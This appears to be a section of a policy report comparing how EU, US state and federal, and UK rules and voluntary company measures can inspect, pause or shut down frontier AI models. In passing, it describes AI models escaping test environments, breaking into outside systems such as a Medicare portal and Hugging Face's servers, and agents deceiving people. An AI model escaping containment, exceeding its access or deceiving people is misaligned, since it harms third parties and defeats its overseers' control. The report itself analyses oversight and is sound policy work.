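| California's SB 53 | Nobody; developers report to the state | At release, after incidents and during internal use | The developer's own reports | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A state office that reviews developers | At release and after incidents | The developer's own reports | No |
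| UK AI Security Institute | The institute's testers | Often before release | Whatever the company grants | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside organisations the company admits | During development | At Anthropic, comparable to an employee's | No |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress) | Private auditors | During development and use | Audits, plus incident reports to officials | Yes, for limited periods |

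### The European Union's powers and their gaps

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but the Commission could enforce those duties only from 2 August 2026. The Commission may evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that officials may also interview a company's staff. In extreme cases the AI Office can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

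The office that holds these powers is small, with about 125 staff, 38 of them recently added. It took months to test Anthropic's model Mythos after the United States issued export control orders, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. An EU official admitted that such a delay could happen again. The right to test a model is less useful when another government can delay its delivery. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments, which would reduce its reliance on companies' accounts of their models but would not prevent such delays.

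The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, covering security, testing by outside experts and the monitoring of models after release. The largest companies answered. Lawyers describe the requests' legal force differently. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* calls such requests legally binding and dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company need not reply to a simple request about a finished AI system, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. If the same rule applied to these requests about models, the first use of Europe's new powers relied partly on voluntary cooperation.

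Article 55 of the Act also requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their summer break-ins before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. But in May, OpenAI's models had left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. The Commission has admitted that OpenAI never submitted the report the Act required for that incident (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

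On 6 November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the reports had not given her officials an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and a duty to report cannot help in those cases.

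The AI Act may not apply to most of the incidents under inquiry, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and most of the incidents happened during tests or training. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test environment at all. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape is not obviously a test of that kind. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, pointed out that the Act regulates products and relies on concepts such as placing something on the market.

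The Commission's statements do not quite agree on when the duties apply. It told Soares that they apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. An official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gave a narrower account, in which the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they take effect if the model gets out and affects the EU market. Under the narrower reading, officials could investigate after a break-in but would have little authority to prevent one.

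Article 55 may let the Commission act despite the exemption, because it also requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of developing a model. The Commission could treat an escape as evidence of a poor risk assessment. It received the companies' replies on 24 November and expected to open a formal investigation in December or January, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, which relays a Bloomberg report. By early December, the Commission had imposed no penalty.

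Even a ban from the market might achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can say it has shut down the offending model and now uses another. He thought it more important to settle what regulators can require in advance, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer fixes the safety problems.

### American laws and bills

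California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, describe the risks of new models when they release them, and send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It gives state officials no right to examine a model or order its withdrawal. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes.

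SB 53's definition of an incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody, so it would probably have qualified only if the agents' deception had met a separate test. A stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

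New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits this ban. The sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act said that their bill, as introduced, would override state laws including New York's, California's and Illinois's SB 315.

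Deadlines like these help only after a company has noticed an incident. OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare break-in, so even with a duty to tell Australia within 72 hours of discovery, the government would have heard 57 days after the event instead of 83. With a 15-day limit, it would have heard after 69 days. The state laws would also send the report to an American office, not to the foreign government whose portal the agent had entered.

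The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would go further. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report incidents within 72 hours, including some losses of control that harmed nobody. Larger developers would need an annual independent audit, and the very largest, about five companies, would have to hire a licensed organisation to assess them continuously.

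The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would first have to find in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90. The power over internal use matters because companies' most capable models are often unreleased. But the government would carry the burden of proof, the reverse of Hibbard's arrangement, and the bill as introduced gives officials no power to demand documents. The Secretary might therefore have to prove a danger using only what the developer and its auditors chose to share, although auditors of the five largest companies would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours.

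Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems offered to outside customers. The attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it.

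Neither bill had become law by the start of December. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would not override stricter state laws, and she planned to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both bills will lapse in early January unless the outgoing Congress passes them.

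Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and may want stronger rules, but they lack the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Inspection by invitation

The UK's AI Security Institute has no statutory right to examine a model. Companies give it access voluntarily, and that access is sometimes extensive. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release with the safeguards switched off, which gave it better evidence than a Californian official could demand. But a company that disliked the institute's findings could refuse access to its next model. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. A government update on AI that month listed no bill for the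 most advanced models.

US President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The accord may still make audits normal, and a later law could then require them. For now, an auditor who finds a dangerous model can inform the company's board but cannot make the company stop.

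The evaluators that Anthropic has promised to embed within the company come closest to Hibbard's inspectors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the pledge in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators inside a company can watch a model develop, question the engineers and notice when an official report leaves something out.

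The resemblance to Hibbard's scheme ends when the evaluators and the developer disagree. His inspectors would work for the government and could stop any project that failed to convince them. An embedded evaluator depends on the company for access and can at most publish a warning, perhaps with redactions like those Anthropic made to METR's assessment. A law could fix these weaknesses fairly simply by giving evaluators a right of entry and requiring them to report serious dangers to a regulator. The FRONTIER Act would do part of this for the largest companies, and would require a congressional watchdog to check each year whether the auditors remained independent of the industry.

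### Why AI is harder to approve than a drug

Hibbard's licensing scheme resembles how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this approval regulation in *An FDA for AI?*. The regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. Because the company needs permission to sell, it tests more thoroughly than it otherwise would. It also has a reason to behave well, since it will need permission for future products.

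Testing before approval works for drugs partly because a drug is a particular molecule that stays the same in every patient, so doctors can combine evidence from thousands of people. But an AI model can change after approval, when somebody trains it further or connects it to new software. A regulator would have to decide how large a change makes it a new product, and how far test results from the old version still apply.

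AI also differs from drugs in when it can do harm. A drug that fails its trials usually sits on a shelf and endangers nobody, but an unreleased AI model can do harm if somebody steals it or, as in 2026, if it gets out of a test. Approval at release would have come too late for most of that year's known incidents. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval earlier, before a large training run or before a company operates a large data centre.

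Drug regulators also know roughly what can go wrong. They have measured liver damage for decades and can estimate how often a drug will cause it. Nobody has a comparable list of AI failures, let alone their probabilities, so testers mostly look for the failures they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing with the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before the 2008 crisis, which failed to include a severe enough fall in house prices.

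Enforcement is imperfect even for medicines. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they were supposed to do. Banks are supervised far more closely. Carpenter and Ezell cite a figure of more than 60,000 bank examiners in American government agencies in 2022, about 480 times the staff of the EU's AI Office, though banking is a much larger industry.

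Carpenter and Ezell considered the two greatest obstacles to be enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, but they did not think either was permanent. In 1906 the US government could remove bad drugs only after they had gone on sale. It began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. AI regulators could learn in the same way from incident reports, standard tests and lighter rules. They could also ask the owners of large data centres to report big training runs, which would make it harder to develop a model in secret.

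Medical regulators often approve a cancer drug because it slows tumour growth, without waiting to learn whether patients live longer. An AI regulator could similarly treat a system's escape from a test environment as an early sign of danger, though nobody has yet shown how well such escapes predict a catastrophe.

The FDA took 56 years to go from removing bad drugs to requiring proof that new ones worked. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning this gradually is a problem for AI, because the worst accidents may be irreversible. China already requires companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. But the assessment focuses on the content of a service's answers, so regulators can learn little from it about whether to approve an unreleased model that might escape.

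### Pauses that companies chose

As far as is publicly known, companies, not governments, halted the most advanced AI work in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run of this type until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

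After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It promised to resume training only when confident it had additional safeguards, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra later that autumn. OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after running its own tests.

These decisions show that a developer can stop quickly when it wants to, probably faster than an official who must first prove a danger. They are less useful as a model for regulation because each company decided which work was too risky, how long to stop and what would count as fixed. The pauses also came only after break-ins.

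Anthropic's safety policy had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company that pauses alone may only let a less careful rival overtake it. This is also a reason for a rule that covers every company, since one that would pause if its competitors did needs some assurance that they will. In his September essay, Amodei accordingly called for the industry to coordinate its pace.

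### Models and countries that an order cannot reach

A government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. A regulator that wrongly permits an open-weight release therefore cannot undo the mistake, though it can correct a wrongful delay by allowing the release later.

This is a good reason to inspect open-weight models more strictly before release, but not a reason for governments to ban them all, because defenders use them too, as Hugging Face did in July.

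National borders limit regulators in a similar way. The EU can keep a model off its market, but the developer can still use it in California, and agents running there can reach a server in Europe. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that countries with looser rules may attract laboratories and data centres. But in their history of medicine, European drug rules were once weaker than American ones and became stricter over time, so a race to the lowest standard is not inevitable.

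Rivalry between the United States and China makes common rules harder to agree on. Trump has vowed never to "stifle" AI, and members of Congress from both parties have sought tighter limits on chip sales to China. Lau and colleagues describe one bill that would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips. On 25 September the two governments still agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

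A message channel between rival governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. A government that found an unidentified AI inside its military network, as Hugging Face did on its own servers, might assume that a rival had sent it. A quick message could correct the mistake if the rival knew what its own companies' agents were doing. But the channel would not give either government the right to inspect or stop the other's projects.

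### The risk of slowing careful developers and concentrating power

Rules place the greatest burden on the companies that obey them. A six-month approval process would delay a careful developer but not an illegal project. Hibbard answered that outlaws would have to work in hiding and with fewer resources. Modern bills also spare most companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, described it as "focusing only on the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A common rule can even help a careful developer by slowing its rivals equally, and Anthropic's abandoned pledge suggests that having no such rule has drawbacks too.

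Industry groups object more to having many different rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue if companies adopted AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. Even if correct, it would support having one national rule instead of many state ones, not having no rules.

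The danger of concentrated power is harder to answer. Hibbard expected governments to give their AIs the values of political and military power, yet the monopoly he proposed would have put the most capable machines in a government's hands. He relied on a strong public movement to control that government and on treaties to forbid military use. Those protections might weaken just when people needed them, since a state with very capable AI could depend less on its citizens' cooperation.

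Licensing spreads power more widely but still favours large companies, which can better afford lawyers, auditors and long tests. Regulators may find this convenient. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few firms, because officials can keep track of them all. Exempting small developers helps them compete but leaves their projects uninspected, and better algorithms will let those projects build more capable models over time.

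A government could also use the power to shut models down to punish a company that had offended it. The FRONTIER Act would guard against this with a prompt hearing and a duty to lift the order once the danger had passed. These protections take time, which regulators may not have in a fast takeoff. The bill's 45-day provisional order is a reasonable compromise, because it would let the Secretary of Commerce act quickly and justify a longer suspension afterwards. The Secretary would still have to recognise an imminent catastrophe from the available evidence, and Yudkowsky doubted that officials could do that.
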